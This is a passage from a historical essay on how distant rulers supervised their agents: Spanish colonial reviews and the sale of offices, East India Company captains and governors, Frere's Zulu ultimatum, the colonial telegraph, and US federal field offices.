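The crown deliberately gave several authorities the same functions. A viceroy dealing with Indigenous affairs had to contend with the audiencia, which was responsible for the legal defence of Indigenous people, with bishops, who were their official protectors, and with treasury officials, who cared about the tribute. All of them could write to Spain, so a governor could not easily hide his own misconduct. The overlap also caused constant quarrels over jurisdiction. Three reports that took eight months to arrive were no more current than one, so the overlap helped the crown to judge its officials but did little to help it direct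 them.

Town councils, holders of encomiendas and private individuals also sent complaints to the Council in great numbers, though this was easier for the rich and the literate. Indigenous people in Mexico could also take complaints to a special court in Mexico City, the General Indian Court, without sending them across the Atlantic. *Justice as Checks and Balances* (2021) examines this court.

Every crown appointee except the clergy faced a *residencia*, a public judicial review, at the end of his term. A specially appointed judge invited accusations, heard the official's defence, passed sentence and sent the findings to the Council. Heavy fines, confiscation and prison were the usual penalties for serious offences. The review suited a distant ruler because nobody had to catch the official in the act, and it gave officials on short terms something to fear besides dismissal.

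The *visita* was a secret inspection that could take place at any time during an official's service. The crown used it mainly in a crisis, and it could cover one official or a whole viceroyalty. An inspector with general powers could question anyone from the viceroy down, and Phelan thinks it debatable whether the inspector or the viceroy then held the higher authority. The visita partly overcame message delay by sending someone with the crown's authority to the place concerned, though the inspector was himself a distant agent of the crown.

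The Marquis of Montesclaros, viceroy of Peru from 1607 to 1615, compared both procedures to gusts of wind in the street, which raise dust and rubbish and make everyone cover their heads. He was subject to them himself, so he was not neutral. But the Council often reversed or altered the sentences of residencias, and Phelan thinks this suggests that some judges were biased and some defendants had friends at court. He still believes that officials never forgot the reviews and behaved better because of them. That is plausible, but he gives no conviction rate and doesn't compare these officials with any who escaped review.

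The crown made other rules to stop officials from becoming attached to local interests. From 1549 it banned audiencia judges from doing business in their districts, and from 1575 it banned them and their families from marrying there. Some thirty laws in the 1681 code restricted what a judge could do.

In early New Spain, the viceroy's government usually appointed a corregidor for one year and then often moved him to another district. Reporting a problem to Madrid and getting an answer might take longer than that. The short term left a corregidor little time to make local friends or learn the district.

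### What mercury revealed

The best quantitative evidence on what the crown gained by watching its officials comes from silver mining. *Fiscal Legibility and State Development* (Garfias and Sellars 2021) studies the replacement of encomiendas by corregimientos, districts governed by salaried officials called corregidores. The holder of an encomienda usually kept it for life. He collected the tribute, kept order and retained a large share of the revenue. A corregidor cost the crown much less, and the government could dismiss him.

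Dismissal is useful only if the ruler can tell a lazy official from an unlucky one. In Garfias and Sellars's model, p is the chance of a good year in the district, and q is the chance that the ruler's own information about the year is correct. The chance of wrongly dismissing an official who has worked hard is then

(1 − p) × (1 − q)

Suppose three years in ten are bad. If the ruler's information is right 60 per cent of the time, he wrongly dismisses a hard-working official in 12 per cent of years. If it is right 90 per cent of the time, the figure falls to 3 per cent. When wrong dismissals are common and replacing people is costly, the ruler does better to leave the encomienda alone and let its holder keep the money.

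In the 1550s miners in Mexico began refining silver with mercury. Almost all of Mexico's mercury came from Spain, and from 1559 the crown had a monopoly on it. A pound of mercury yielded roughly one mark of silver, about half a pound, so officials could compare the mercury a district had bought with the silver it had declared. They also learned something about the wider economy, because busy mines paid wages and bought food from nearby communities.

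Garfias and Sellars measured the share of encomiendas that the crown had taken over in each of 144 districts, by decade, from 1520 to 1650. They then compared how this share changed in mining districts and elsewhere. Before the new process, the share followed a similar trend in both groups. Afterwards, it rose by 13 to 15 percentage points more in the mining districts, with a standard error of about 4 points.

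The process also made poor ore worth mining, so the crown may have wanted closer control of these districts because they were richer. To test this, Garfias and Sellars looked at cochineal, a red dye whose price tripled between 1580 and 1620. The boom made dye districts richer but no easier to observe. Its estimated effect on direct rule was between 1 and 4 points, too small to distinguish from zero. This supports their explanation but does not settle it, because they had no district figures for silver output or mining profits, and the dye boom came a generation later, when the crown had already taken over many encomiendas.

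The effect of mercury was also larger in districts with more towns, where Garfias and Sellars expect that rebels would have found it harder to organise. It was about 8 points in districts with five towns and 18 points in districts with eleven. In their summary of the published version, *Fiscal legibility and state development* (2024), they add that the affected areas later received more post offices. Once the crown had officials it could dismiss, it had a reason to pay for more information about them.

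None of this made letters travel faster. The mercury accounts described past production, so they were good evidence of whether last year's official had done his job but no help in deciding what to do now. Much of the control that encomienda holders lost went to the government in Mexico City, which appointed the corregidores and was itself months away from Madrid.

### Selling the posts

From 1670 the crown began to undo its own safeguards by selling senior colonial posts, including corregidor, governor, treasury official and audiencia judge. Charles II needed the money for his wars. Guardado (2025), in the *Introduction* to a book on the practice, counts more than 2,600 sales by the time the crown stopped in 1751. A post as corregidor or alcalde mayor cost about 4,000 pesos on average, or forty-four years of daily wages for an Indigenous labourer. Historians estimate that the holder could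 make between 60,000 and 150,000 pesos from it. The posts were attractive partly because officials far from Madrid worked with little supervision.

The sales changed who governed. Earlier appointees had mostly been nobles or men whose careers depended on royal favour. Buyers had weaker ties to the crown and a purchase price to recover. They could also choose a post that suited their business, so a merchant could bid for a post in a port and profit from smuggling. This defeated the rules on marriage and trade, which were meant to keep officials apart from local interests. The crown found it hard to dismiss a buyer even for known misconduct, because it would have had to refund him.

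Messages were no slower after 1670 than before, so the sales of posts come close to testing what happens when officials' goals diverge further from the crown's while the delay stays the same. Guardado finds that uprisings against colonial authorities became more frequent, particularly where the crown had sold posts most heavily. Buyers preferred provinces where they could extract the most, which might have rebelled anyway, but she reports that the pattern also holds when comparing otherwise similar areas.

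Better information would not have stopped colonial officials from abusing their posts. In the 1740s two Spanish officials who had spent years undercover in what are now Ecuador and Peru sent the crown a secret report that described the abuses and named the sale of offices as a cause. The crown stopped selling offices in 1751, when it was at peace and its budget was balanced, but many buyers kept their posts for years. In the 1770s the bishop of Arequipa, in southern Peru, was still writing to the king about the same abuses.

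## How did trading companies control servants half a world away?

The Spanish crown sold posts to men who meant to profit from them, and the English East India Company let its employees, whom it called servants, trade for themselves while they worked for it. The company received a royal monopoly on English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope in 1600, and for a century and a half it mainly traded silver for pepper, cotton, silk and tea. After its victory at Plassey in Bengal in 1757, it also became a ruler. By 1805 it governed about half of India and dominated most of the rest. Its directors in London planned little of this. Governors who exceeded their instructions built much of the empire, and ship captains who disobeyed orders helped to build the trade.

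### A letter to Calcutta and back

The voyage from London to Bombay round the Cape took 117 days on average, according to Qatar Digital Library's *London to Basra in Twenty-Two Days*, and Calcutta, the company's capital in Bengal, was farther. Some news travelled faster. In 1814 word of peace in Europe reached Basra, near the Persian Gulf, in 22 days, but it still had to go on to Bombay by sea. War with France could close the quickest overland route.

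Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, gives the dates of one complete exchange. On 3 May 1804 the House of Commons voted its thanks for a recent campaign in India. The governor-general, Richard Wellesley, passed the thanks on to his officers, collected some of their answers and replied from Calcutta on 30 May 1805. The Speaker reported his letter to the House on 22 January 1806, more than twenty months after the vote. An urgent exchange could have been quicker, since nobody had any reason to hurry this one.

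The directors could decide matters that allowed a delay of a year or two, such as how much silver to send, which goods to order for a later season and whom to employ. More urgent decisions, such as whether to pay that week's price in Surat or how to answer a prince who was raiding an ally, could not wait for their instructions. Even their market news came from the people they were trying to supervise. Erikson and Bearman (2006), in *Malfeasance and the Foundations for Global Trade*, note that ships' officers carried home the reports of the company's merchants in Asia, and suspect that months at sea together made it easier for the officers to collude.

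### Bonds, private trade and dismissal

The company first relied on oaths and bonds. An employee who signed a bond promised to forfeit a sum of money if he broke his contract. Edward Barlow, first mate of the *Delight* in 1682, wrote that the company made its men swear not to deal in the goods it traded, and then demanded a bond of £500 or £1,000. He wrote "let their own consciences be the judge" of how well they had kept the oath. Barlow later became a captain and traded privately himself.

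Hejeebu's *Contract Enforcement in the English East India Company* (2005) finds that salaries and bonds did little to enforce the company's contracts, but that allowing private trade and threatening dismissal together worked. The company's merchants in Asia used its resources in their own business, so a merchant who lost his post lost much more than his salary. In the deterrence formula given earlier, permitted private trade is part of the income that a dishonest agent risks losing. High mortality weakened the threat of dismissal. Erikson and Bearman cite death rates of 15 to 20 per cent per sailing season.

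Dismissal was an even weaker threat against ship captains. The company leased its ships, and until the 1780s the owners could sell a captaincy or leave it to an heir, so the directors had little say in who commanded. Around 1620 the company dismissed and fined captains it caught trading privately, Erikson told Columbia Magazine. Later it also offered gratuities to captains who came home on time.

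### Government on paper

In each of its main settlements, the company made a governor share power with a small council. The council decided by vote, and a member who disagreed could record his reasons. Clerks then copied the papers for London. When the Bombay government deposed the raja of Satara in 1839, the directors received the local officer's report and the written opinions of the governor and his councillors. They could see afterwards who had argued for what, so a councillor who expected a plan to fail had good reason to object in writing. But the record was of little use if a governor acted first and wrote his minute later.

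The company also separated recruitment from promotion. A director could nominate a young man to the service, but officials in India decided whether he rose to a senior post. By the time he was ready for one, the director had usually left office and could no longer help him.

### The Dutch and Hudson's Bay companies

The Dutch East India Company was richer than the English one for most of the seventeenth century, and it tried harder to keep control of its servants. It reserved the trade between Asian ports for itself and ran it from a single headquarters at Batavia, now Jakarta. A merchant in India could get an answer from Batavia much sooner than from Amsterdam.

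But officials in Batavia had interests of their own. Erikson and Bearman summarise a 1996 study of the Dutch company by the sociologist Julia Adams, who found that these officials protected their existing income and missed new markets, above all direct trade with China. The growth of English trade also made it harder for the Dutch to police their own employees, because it gave those with illicit fortunes more ways to send money to Europe. Adams connects this with the breakdown of Dutch control.

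By the 1720s and 1730s, the English company's trade and share price were growing faster than its rival's. Its looser control may have helped, but it also moved more readily from spices into cotton, tea and coffee, which Europeans were buying more and more. Comparing only two companies cannot separate the effects of these differences.

The Hudson's Bay Company, which bought furs in what is now northern Canada, kept a closer hold on its managers. Ice closed the bay for most of the year and the company's ships normally came once each summer, so an exchange of letters took about as long as one with India. Carlos and Nicholas (1990), in *Agency Problems in Early Chartered Companies*, point to the company's employment contracts, its control systems and the social structure it created at its posts to dispute historians' earlier claim that such delays left chartered companies unable to control their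 managers. The company hired almost all its men in Britain, as Stephen (2009) describes in *Covenant Servants*, and came to recruit heavily in the Orkney Islands.

Carlos and Nicholas (1993) then fitted a model of the managers' incentives to the company's records and estimated that the company did control them. Well-hidden private trade would not appear in those records, so the estimate may be too favourable. But the managers had few opportunities for such trade, because they dealt mainly in furs and could hardly send them to Europe except on the company's own ships. The Royal African Company, founded at about the same time, had serious trouble with agents who could easily trade for themselves. The goods an agent handled and the buyers he could reach seem to have mattered at least as much as the time letters took.

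### The captains who stayed too long

In the 1660s and 1670s the English company gradually withdrew from trade between Asian ports, which it called the country trade, and by 1680 it had left it to individuals. Captains received space in the hold for their own goods. The directors expected ships to sail home after about six months in Asia, but many captains stayed for more than a year, buying in one port and selling in another, while the company paid the shipowners for the delay.

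Erikson and Bearman used a catalogue of ships' logs covering 4,572 voyages between 1601 and 1833 to measure how these captains affected the company's trade. No captain recorded his own misconduct, so they inferred it from the route. They counted a voyage as private trade if it lasted longer than average for its season and returned to a port it had already visited. They left out voyages that only went back and forth between two ports, because the company sometimes hired out its ships for such trips. They classified 1,070 voyages from 1680 to 1764 and counted 288 of them as private trade.

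They checked it against the captains' careers, since a man trading for himself needed to know the local officials, taxes and bribes.

| Regions on the route that the captain already knew | Voyages | Share classed as private trade |
|---|---|---|
| None | 303 | 26% |
| One | 367 | 18% |
| Two | 254 | 30% |
| Three | 105 | 38% |
| Four or more | 41 | 66% |

The share rises with experience, as it should if the test works. The first row is an exception, probably because newcomers often missed the season by mistake.

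Erikson and Bearman then drew the network of ports linked by the company's ships in each four-year period, removed the private voyages, and measured how far the rest held together. If z is the number of ports and aᵢ is the number in each connected piece, the basic measure is

H = Σ (aᵢ ÷ z)²

If thirty ports are all connected, H = 1. If they split into separate groups of twenty and ten, H falls to about 0.56. For comparison, the study removed an equal number of official voyages to the same destinations. It also built 100 simulated networks for each period by removing official voyages at random.

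Removing the private voyages always damaged the networks more. Without them, the networks that began in 1712, 1720 and 1728 each split in two, so the company's official voyages alone did not connect its eastern and western markets. Private traders were twice as likely as other captains to reach new ports that later became part of the company's network.

Some of this follows from the definition, because a long voyage that doubles back will usually connect more ports than a direct one, and the comparison voyages were matched only by destination. The splits are better evidence because they show which ports the official voyages left unconnected.

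The directors had not planned any of it. Their letters urged captains to hurry, and payments for late ships may have reached 36 per cent of profits in some seasons. Erikson (2014), in *Between monopoly and free trade*, attributes the company's success to the directors' policy of letting employees pursue their own business. The two accounts are compatible because the directors allowed private trade but did not want captains to delay the company's ships for it.

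The arrangement worked because a captain's interests overlapped with the company's. He knew current prices, which company officials in London did not, and he risked his own money on what he knew. The contacts he made remained useful to the company after he had gone home. Delayed cargoes caused losses, but the company could bear them.

Other people could suffer much more from a captain's freedom. In 1746 Henry Kent, captain of the *Dragon*, landed at a port near Borneo that no other company voyage ever recorded. On his last voyage, which began in 1752, he spent months in Madagascar trading guns and alcohol for enslaved people, and took at least 74 of them aboard. The company was not officially in the slave trade at the time. Kent then sailed between Madras, Calcutta and Sumatra, missed his sailing season and stayed an extra year.

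### Parliament and Warren Hastings

After Plassey, the company used its new wealth and power to tighten its hold on the captains, and its ships went to fewer ports. But its officials ashore could now tax and judge people as well as trade with them, and those people could not dismiss the officials.

Parliament first intervened with the Regulating Act of 1773, which aimed to bring British principles of government to Bengal and to end corruption there. It failed at both, according to Banglapedia's *Pitt's India Act, 1784*. The act made Warren Hastings governor-general but gave him only one vote on a council of five, and a majority consistently opposed him. Parliament also created a Supreme Court in Calcutta to protect Indians from Europeans. Parliament failed to define where the court's powers ended and the government's began, according to *Hastings's Administration*, and the two were soon in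 conflict.

A hostile council could stop a governor-general immediately, which nobody in London could do. But it could also stop him when he was right, and only London could settle the quarrel. In 1786 Parliament allowed the governor-general to overrule his council, though its members could still record their dissent.

At home, Parliament placed the directors under supervision. The *1784 India Act* separated the company's trade from its rule in India and created a Board of Control, made up of six privy councillors, to oversee that rule. According to its full title, the bill would also establish a court for the "more speedy and effectual trial" of offences committed in the East Indies. Philip Francis, an MP who had led the opposition to Hastings in Calcutta, published his objections to the bill as *Two Speeches in the House of Commons on the Original East-India Bill*.

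The Commons then impeached Hastings, which meant prosecuting him before the House of Lords. The charges included his treatment of the raja of Benares in 1781. The trial opened in 1788, three years after he had come home, and ended with his acquittal in 1795. It ruined him financially, so it may have frightened other officials. But it could not restore the raja, and later governors-general could see from it that a verdict might come fourteen years after the act.

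### Wellesley's war with Holkar

When Wellesley took office in May 1798, two acts of Parliament had already condemned "schemes of conquest and extension of dominion" in India, and the company had forbidden its officials to enlarge its territory by war, negotiation or intrigue, according to the charges in Hansard. By early 1804 he had destroyed the state of Mysore, taken a large part of Oudh from its ruler and defeated two of the leading Maratha princes of central India, Sindia and the raja of Nagpur.

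A third Maratha prince, Holkar, had stayed out of that war and had a large army to feed. He demanded territory from the British and raided their ally, the raja of Jaipur. Wellesley decided that keeping an army in the field to watch Holkar would cost more than fighting him. The dates below come mainly from *Lord Wellesley’s Administration continued, 1804–5*, part of a Victorian history favorable to Wellesley.

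| Date | Event | Days since the order for war |
|---|---|---|
| 16 April 1804 | Wellesley orders his generals to attack Holkar | 0 |
| 3 May 1804 | The Commons votes thanks for the previous Maratha war | 17 |
| 31 August 1804 | The last survivors of a British column under Colonel Monson reach Agra, after a retreat that destroyed five battalions | 137 |
| 7 October 1804 | Holkar appears before Delhi, which holds out | 174 |
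| 17 November 1804 | British cavalry scatters Holkar's horsemen, four days after his infantry's defeat at Deeg | 215 |
| 4 April 1805 | The directors' secretary signs a draft censure of Wellesley | 353 |
| 21 April 1805 | The British army leaves Bharatpur after a siege that cost 3,200 killed and wounded | 370 |
| 30 July 1805 | Lord Cornwallis lands in Calcutta and replaces Wellesley | 470 |

If Wellesley's order had left for London the day he gave it and travelled at the average speed for the Bombay route, and the directors had answered within the hour, their reply would have arrived on 6 December, more than three months after Monson's disaster and about three weeks after Holkar's main defeats. The new governor-general arrived nearly eight months after that date.

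By then the war was almost over. Holkar had only 3,000 or 4,000 exhausted cavalry, and Wellesley, who now wanted peace, had decided to return the disputed territories of Gohud and Gwalior to Sindia. According to the Victorian history, another month or two would have settled everything. That judgment is partisan, but Cornwallis had certainly come to correct a situation that no longer existed. He wanted to give up the company's alliances and lands west of the river Jumna, a much larger retreat than Wellesley had in mind, and so was overshooting like the ruler in the garrison model.

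Wellesley had similar trouble with his own subordinates. He advised General Lake, who commanded in the north, to recall Monson's column or strengthen it, but Lake did neither. In the south his brother Arthur, the future Duke of Wellington, negotiated peace with Sindia without knowing that the governor-general meant to make Gohud independent. When Major Malcolm, the British envoy, argued for Sindia's side, Wellesley replied that "Major Malcolm's business is to obey my orders". Sindia used slow communication to his advantage by sending a defiant letter with an agent who travelled slowly to Calcutta, watching how the war went, and delivered it four months after its date.

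London was divided over these conquests, so they were not simply made against its wishes. The Commons thanked Wellesley for one Maratha war without knowing that he had begun another. The directors' secret committee had signed a paper approving the treaties with Oudh, although one speaker in Hansard disputed that the directors as a whole had agreed. The president of the Board of Control wrote privately to the governor-general, who could take encouragement from those letters when the official ones were hostile. Wellesley's goals were far from the directors' but closer to the ministers', and he could choose which of them to heed.

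### Judgment in London

The directors' case against Wellesley was partly about how he handled official letters and records. The National Archives' *Administration of Marquis Wellesley, with other political and administrative papers* lists the documents they gathered to support their draft censure. Some concerned letters between the governments in India that bypassed their councils. Others concerned minutes that Wellesley had entered in the council's record while he was absent, sometimes after officials had already acted on them. If the directors were right, he had weakened the system of written dissent they used to judge their governors.

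The Board of Control rejected the draft within weeks, and in November 1805 it told the directors that they had to submit to the government's opinion in political matters. Travers's *Era of gentlemanly capitalism secured jewel in the crown* describes directors caught between an expanding British state and powerful governments in India, and suggests that the company's institutions at home may have lost any real power.

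James Paull, a merchant who had made his fortune in Oudh, brought charges against Wellesley in Parliament in 1806. In a debate recorded in Hansard as *Affairs of India*, he recalled the trial of Hastings, but Charles James Fox, who had helped to prosecute Hastings, said that he had shrunk from Indian impeachments ever since. Paull lost his seat and killed himself. Another member took up the case, but the Commons rejected that member's resolutions by 182 votes to 31 and then passed one praising Wellesley's zeal.

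The company's shareholders condemned Wellesley by 928 votes to 195. He had doubled the company's territory, and most of it remained British. About thirty years later the directors granted him £20,000 and ordered a statue of him for their headquarters.

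## Did the telegraph end the independence of distant officials?

In 1879 a telegram from London could reach Bombay in a few hours, but no cable yet ran to South Africa. The British high commissioner there, Sir Bartle Frere, began a war that his government had asked him to avoid. Parliament then spent days arguing over what each side had known and when, so his decision is unusually well documented. It can be compared with decisions made in colonies that already had a cable.

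### Frere's ultimatum

The British colony of Natal bordered the Zulu kingdom of Cetshwayo. Estimates of his army ranged from 20,000 to 60,000 men. In 1877 Britain annexed the Transvaal, a Boer republic whose settlers occupied land that the Zulus also claimed. A boundary commission ruled in favour of the Zulus in mid-1878. Frere did not announce the ruling until December, and he attached a list of demands to it. Cetshwayo had to disband his army, accept a British resident in his country and surrender men who had raided Natal.

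Most dates in the table come from Hansard. Sir Michael Hicks Beach was the colonial secretary, Frere's superior in London.

| Date | In South Africa | In London |
|---|---|---|
| 10 September 1878 | Frere asks for two more battalions | |
| 17 October | | Hicks Beach refuses and hopes that prudence will avert a war |
| 19 November | Frere telegraphs that he has invited Cetshwayo to send men to hear the award | |
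| 21 November | | Ministers agree to send troops, for defence only |
| 11 December | The Zulu envoys receive the ultimatum | The first despatch that hints at an aggressive policy arrives |
| 19 December | | Ministers learn what the demands are |
| 11 January 1879 | British troops invade Zululand | |
| 22 January | A Zulu army destroys a British camp at Isandlwana | |
| 23 January | | Hicks Beach regrets that Frere did not consult him |
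| February | | News of the defeat arrives |
| 19 March | | The government censures Frere but keeps him in office |

Letters took 32 to 36 days to reach London. A telegram first had to go by ship to the nearest cable station, and Colonel Mure, a member of Parliament, said the whole journey took two weeks. The demands arrived by letter on 19 December, so Frere must have posted them around the middle of November. He had kept his government informed, but the Zulus heard the demands about a month after he posted them, too soon for a reply to arrive.

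In December members of Parliament asked Hicks Beach about a report in *The Times* that Frere had sent an ultimatum. He read them Frere's telegram of 19 November, which mentioned the award and "further communications regarding our future relations". He thought this might lead to a peaceful settlement. The telegram was accurate, but nobody in London could have guessed from it that Frere meant to make the Zulu king give up his army.

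Frere and Hicks Beach also argued more slowly, by mail, about whether war was likely. On 10 December Frere replied to the refusal of 17 October, writing that he could find "little ground for any such hope of avoiding a war", as quoted in a question recorded in Hansard on 27 February. His letter reached Hicks Beach on about 15 January, when the troops had been in Zululand for four days.

Ministers may still have been able to stop the invasion. They knew the demands 23 days before it began, and if a telegram took two weeks to arrive, an order sent on 19 December could have reached Frere at the beginning of January. Mure complained that they sent no answer until 23 January. Hicks Beach told the Commons that once Frere had dictated the terms, nobody could argue that it was safe to withdraw them. The delay therefore mattered most before the ultimatum, because afterwards ministers could have sent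 an order in time but thought that retreating would be more dangerous than going on.

In their mild letter of 23 January, they regretted that Frere had not consulted them, but they did not question his policy and wished it success. They formally censured him only after the news of Isandlwana arrived. Sir Alexander Gordon, a member with military experience, argued that nobody would have heard of a reprimand if Frere had won. Hicks Beach replied that he had waited to read Frere's own defence, which also had to come by sea. The dates are consistent with both explanations.

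### The case for Frere

Robert Hanbury, who opened the second day of debate, said that Frere had acted without orders but not against them. According to Hansard, he read out Frere's commission, which required Frere to take all lawful measures to prevent incursions by neighbouring peoples and to keep the British possessions "in peace and safety". Frere also had local support. Sir Henry Bulwer, the cautious lieutenant-governor of Natal, agreed with his terms in general, and even Bishop Colenso, who defended the Zulus, at first approved of the main terms.

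Hanbury's best argument was that Frere could not safely wait. In December the Tugela, the river on the border, was in flood, and an army could cross it at only two or three points. Two or three months later it would be low, and the Zulus could invade more easily. Frere also had troops at hand and could not be sure of having them later.

If that claim is taken at face value, Frere's response time was two to three months. A full exchange with London, by letter one way and telegram the other, took about seven weeks, so the delay ratio was roughly 0.5 to 0.8. That left the cabinet little time to deliberate, but much of the seven weeks had already passed. Frere could probably have had a reply if he had held back the ultimatum for about three more weeks. His critics doubted that there was any deadline at all, because Natal had bordered the Zulu kingdom for decades without being invaded.

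The claim that Frere had no orders is also weak. He certainly had the October despatch, which expressed hope of avoiding war, because he answered it the day before his officials delivered the ultimatum. The despatch of 21 November, which limited the new troops to defence, probably reached him after the ultimatum. Hanbury had found a War Office telegram of 25 November that promised the troops without conditions, and it may have arrived before that despatch. If so, Frere learned by telegraph that the troops were coming before he learned of the limits on their use.

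After the defeat, ministers forbade Frere to make peace or annex territory without their approval, though news from Natal reached them no faster than before. Gordon pointed out that the war would then have to continue while letters crossed the ocean. Sir Charles Dilke, who moved the censure motion, said that with no telegraph to Natal the government needed a man it fully trusted, and should replace Frere instead of restricting him. Hicks Beach said he still had confidence in Frere and blamed him only for "excess of zeal".

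### Lines within India

Many historians have held that telegraph cables ended the independence of distant officials. Fletcher (2012), in *Communicating Empire*, summarizes their view that the telegraph let a colonial ministry stop its governors before they acted, when previously it could only judge them afterwards. India was Britain's most important colony and the one for which it built the most telegraph lines, so the effect should be easy to see there.

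The first lines, though, ran only within India and did not connect it to London. Construction of the trunk lines began in 1853 under Lord Dalhousie, the governor-general. A year later, he wrote that his government had exchanged messages between Calcutta and Bombay in less than a day, when the exchange would once have taken a month. London was still four to six weeks away by steamer. For more than a decade, the telegraph strengthened the governor-general's control over his own provinces while leaving him almost as independent of London as before.

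The rebellion of 1857 broke out while the network was still unfinished, but according to Headrick, the British found it indispensable. A correspondent of *The Times* thought that without it the commander-in-chief would have lost the effect of half his force, and an official declared that the telegraph had saved India. The historian Deep Kanta Lahiri Choudhury, cited by Fletcher, argues instead that the telegraph played only a perfunctory part in the fighting, and that the Indian government afterwards rescued the telegraph from a dismal state. Enthusiasts for a new technology are poor judges of what it achieved, so the contemporary praise should count for little.

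News of the 1857 rebellion in India took forty days to reach London. The alarmed government ordered a cable through the Red Sea, but it broke before carrying any messages. By the late 1860s there were two overland routes. Messages sent through Russia and Persia took seventeen days on average. Foreign operators handled the messages on both routes, which worried ministers who wanted to send secrets. London did not have a fast line of its own until the cable of 1870.

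Headrick's main finding is about the governed, who could use the same telegraph lines as the government. The rebellion of 1857 had stayed within one part of northern India, but when the viceroy announced the division of Bengal in 1904, protest spread from Calcutta to other regions with the help of newspapers, the post and the telegraph. The government had made this easier by lowering the price of press telegrams. Later the Indian National Congress used telegrams and letters to keep in touch with its regional offices. Headrick does not count the decisions that moved from Calcutta to London after 1870.

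The government also came to depend on its telegraph operators, who could cut the viceroy off from his other agents. In 1908 telegraph workers used the lines to spread a strike through India and Burma. To end it, the government gave in to the European and Eurasian signallers but dismissed many of the poorly paid Indian staff.

### What Ceylon's governors telegraphed

Fletcher tested the idea that the telegraph gave London control over distant officials by reading the telegrams between the governors of Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, and the Colonial Office alongside their letters. The correspondence from 1865 shows how much faster a telegram could be. One governor complained that he had been writing to London about public spending for sixteen months without getting clear instructions. If none came within two days, the money would go unspent for another year. He went ahead with his own plan, and his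 complaint, dated 5 December, arrived 45 days later, on 19 January. On 10 December he sent London his first telegram, which asked for authority to spend surplus funds and took six days to arrive.

From 1870 London and the governor could communicate within a day. They used the telegraph for small and urgent matters. In 1871 the colonial secretary asked the governor to help observe an eclipse, and in 1900 a governor reported that an engineer had died of a snakebite and asked for a successor. A telegram of July 1875 came closer to the control that historians describe. In it, London told the governor to make no judicial appointments "till heard from by next mail". London could stop him with a short message and send its reasons later by ship.

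Messages of that kind were easy to send and powerful, but they were not typical. The registers list about twenty official telegrams for 1873 and about eighty for 1900, while letters ran into the thousands. Clerks often treated a telegram as provisional. The governor would send a letter quoting the telegram he had sent or received, and the office registered the letter.

Some of this was habit. The Colonial Office had organised its work around mail ships that brought bundles of letters on known dates, but telegrams came at any hour. Telegrams also lacked the marks of rank that filled the first page of a formal letter, and they were often hard to read. One telegram from 1875 spelled the name of the colonial secretary, Lord Carnarvon, as "CARNORVOR".

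Fletcher's best example is the failure of the Oriental Bank Corporation, whose notes made up much of Ceylon's currency. The bank suspended payments on 3 May 1884. The governor, who was in the hills at Nuwara Eliya, heard by telegram and reached Colombo early on 5 May. The managers of two other banks asked him to have the government back the failed bank's notes, worth 3.2 million rupees, with an equal value in silver. Refusing might cause a run on the remaining banks, but the colony might lose a large sum if he agreed. He agreed at once, and within five days trade was nearly normal.

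He promised to back the notes without first asking London. He telegraphed the same day about the failure and the government's lost deposits but left out the promise, which by Fletcher's account he did not report until 10 May. He explained that the panic would have spread across the island by the next morning, and that he could not convey the danger in a telegram. A Colonial Office official wrote in the margin, "Why did he conceal what he contemplated".

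The first half of the excuse is reasonable. If the governor had until the next morning, he had less than a day to respond, and an exchange with London could take that long even without time for anyone there to consider the question. But this explains only why he didn't wait for permission. He could have mentioned the guarantee in a telegram he was sending anyway. He seems to have preferred to report a success, as Frere presumably had.

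The panic depended on the telegraph, which had spread the news of the bank's falling shares. The governor feared that telegraphed reports of a run on the banks in Mauritius would set off another in Ceylon, so on 5 May he telegraphed the Colonial Office to ask it to arrange for 250,000 rupees in silver to go from Bombay to Mauritius. A cable therefore shortens the response time in some matters as well as the round trip. If panic that once spread over weeks now spreads in hours, the delay ratio may hardly fall.

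The division of work during the crisis also largely matched the earlier model of two garrisons. The governor decided alone about notes in his own colony. On matters that involved several colonies, such as the bank's total debts and possible lawsuits, he and the governors of Hong Kong and the Straits Settlements exchanged thirty telegrams with the Treasury in two weeks.

Fletcher concludes that the telegraph "did not transform colonial government practices" and became one part of a system that still ran on letters. The evidence from Ceylon supports him, with two reservations. First, a count of telegrams measures only how often people used the telegraph. A governor who knew that officials in London could question him the next day may have behaved differently even if they never did. Second, Ceylon was a fairly quiet colony, so a governor there had few chances to start a war, the kind of decision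 in which ministers would most have wanted to intervene.

### Washington and its field offices

The best measurements of how easier contact affects a government come from the United States, where railways changed the travel time from Washington to each county. In *State Capacity as an Organizational Problem*, Mastrorocco and Teso (2026) digitised the printed registers of federal employees from 1817 to 1905. They excluded the army, the courts and the post office, among others, and mapped where the remaining 304,441 people worked.

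The government employed 917 of these employees at the start of the period and 79,835 at the end. Until 1859, only about 15 per cent of counties had any. Supervising those far from the capital was difficult. In 1851 the Treasury appointed eight appraisers to inspect the customs houses and report back. Mastrorocco and Teso estimate that a tour of the median district took 148 hours of uninterrupted travel, and a tour of the two most remote took 440. The railways of 1890 would have halved these times.

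Departments therefore appointed people they trusted, or whose friends they trusted. A new president's party replaced many officials with its own people, and local offices employed many relatives. Mastrorocco and Teso call this arrangement patrimonial, and contrast it with a bureaucracy, in which officials have stable careers under general rules. They expected faster travel to help bureaucracy replace the patrimonial system, because Washington could check on officials it didn't know.

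They estimated the travel time from Washington to every county in each decade, by the fastest combination of stagecoach, boat and train. By 1900 the average had fallen by 1.2 in logarithms, or about 70 per cent, since 1820. In outline, their equation is

outcome = county effect + year effect + β × log(travel time to Washington) + controls

The county effect removes permanent differences between counties, and the year effect removes anything that happened everywhere at once, such as a new national tax. The estimate then shows whether counties changed more when their journey to Washington shortened more.

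A railway also makes a county richer, and a richer county attracts tax collectors regardless of how well Washington can supervise them. Mastrorocco and Teso therefore controlled for track within the county and for its access to markets in the rest of the country, so their estimate depends on track changes outside the county that shortened the journey to Washington. Medina and Adams counties in Ohio, for example, gained no track between 1840 and 1860, and their access to markets improved equally. But in the 1840s the journey to Washington shortened by 20 per cent from Medina and by only 4 per cent from Adams, while in the 1850s the journey from Adams shortened more.

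As a further check, they measured travel times to eight other large cities, including New York and Chicago. Shorter journeys to those cities had no detectable effect on whether a county had federal officials. Only the journey to Washington mattered, which is what we would expect if the cause is supervision or some other contact with the government rather than general growth.

The table shows the change associated with a travel time one standard deviation shorter. For the first row, the source's figures imply that this means cutting travel time by somewhat more than half.

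| Outcome in a county | Change |
|---|---|
| At least one federal employee | 10 percentage points more likely, about a third of the average |
| At least one manager, among counties with the same number of federal staff | 39 per cent more likely, from an average of 32 per cent |
| Share of managers and clerks who left within two years | 10 percentage points lower |
| Share of other workers who left within two years | No clear change |
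| Share of staff born in the South, after the Civil War | 14 percentage points higher, from an average of 26 per cent |

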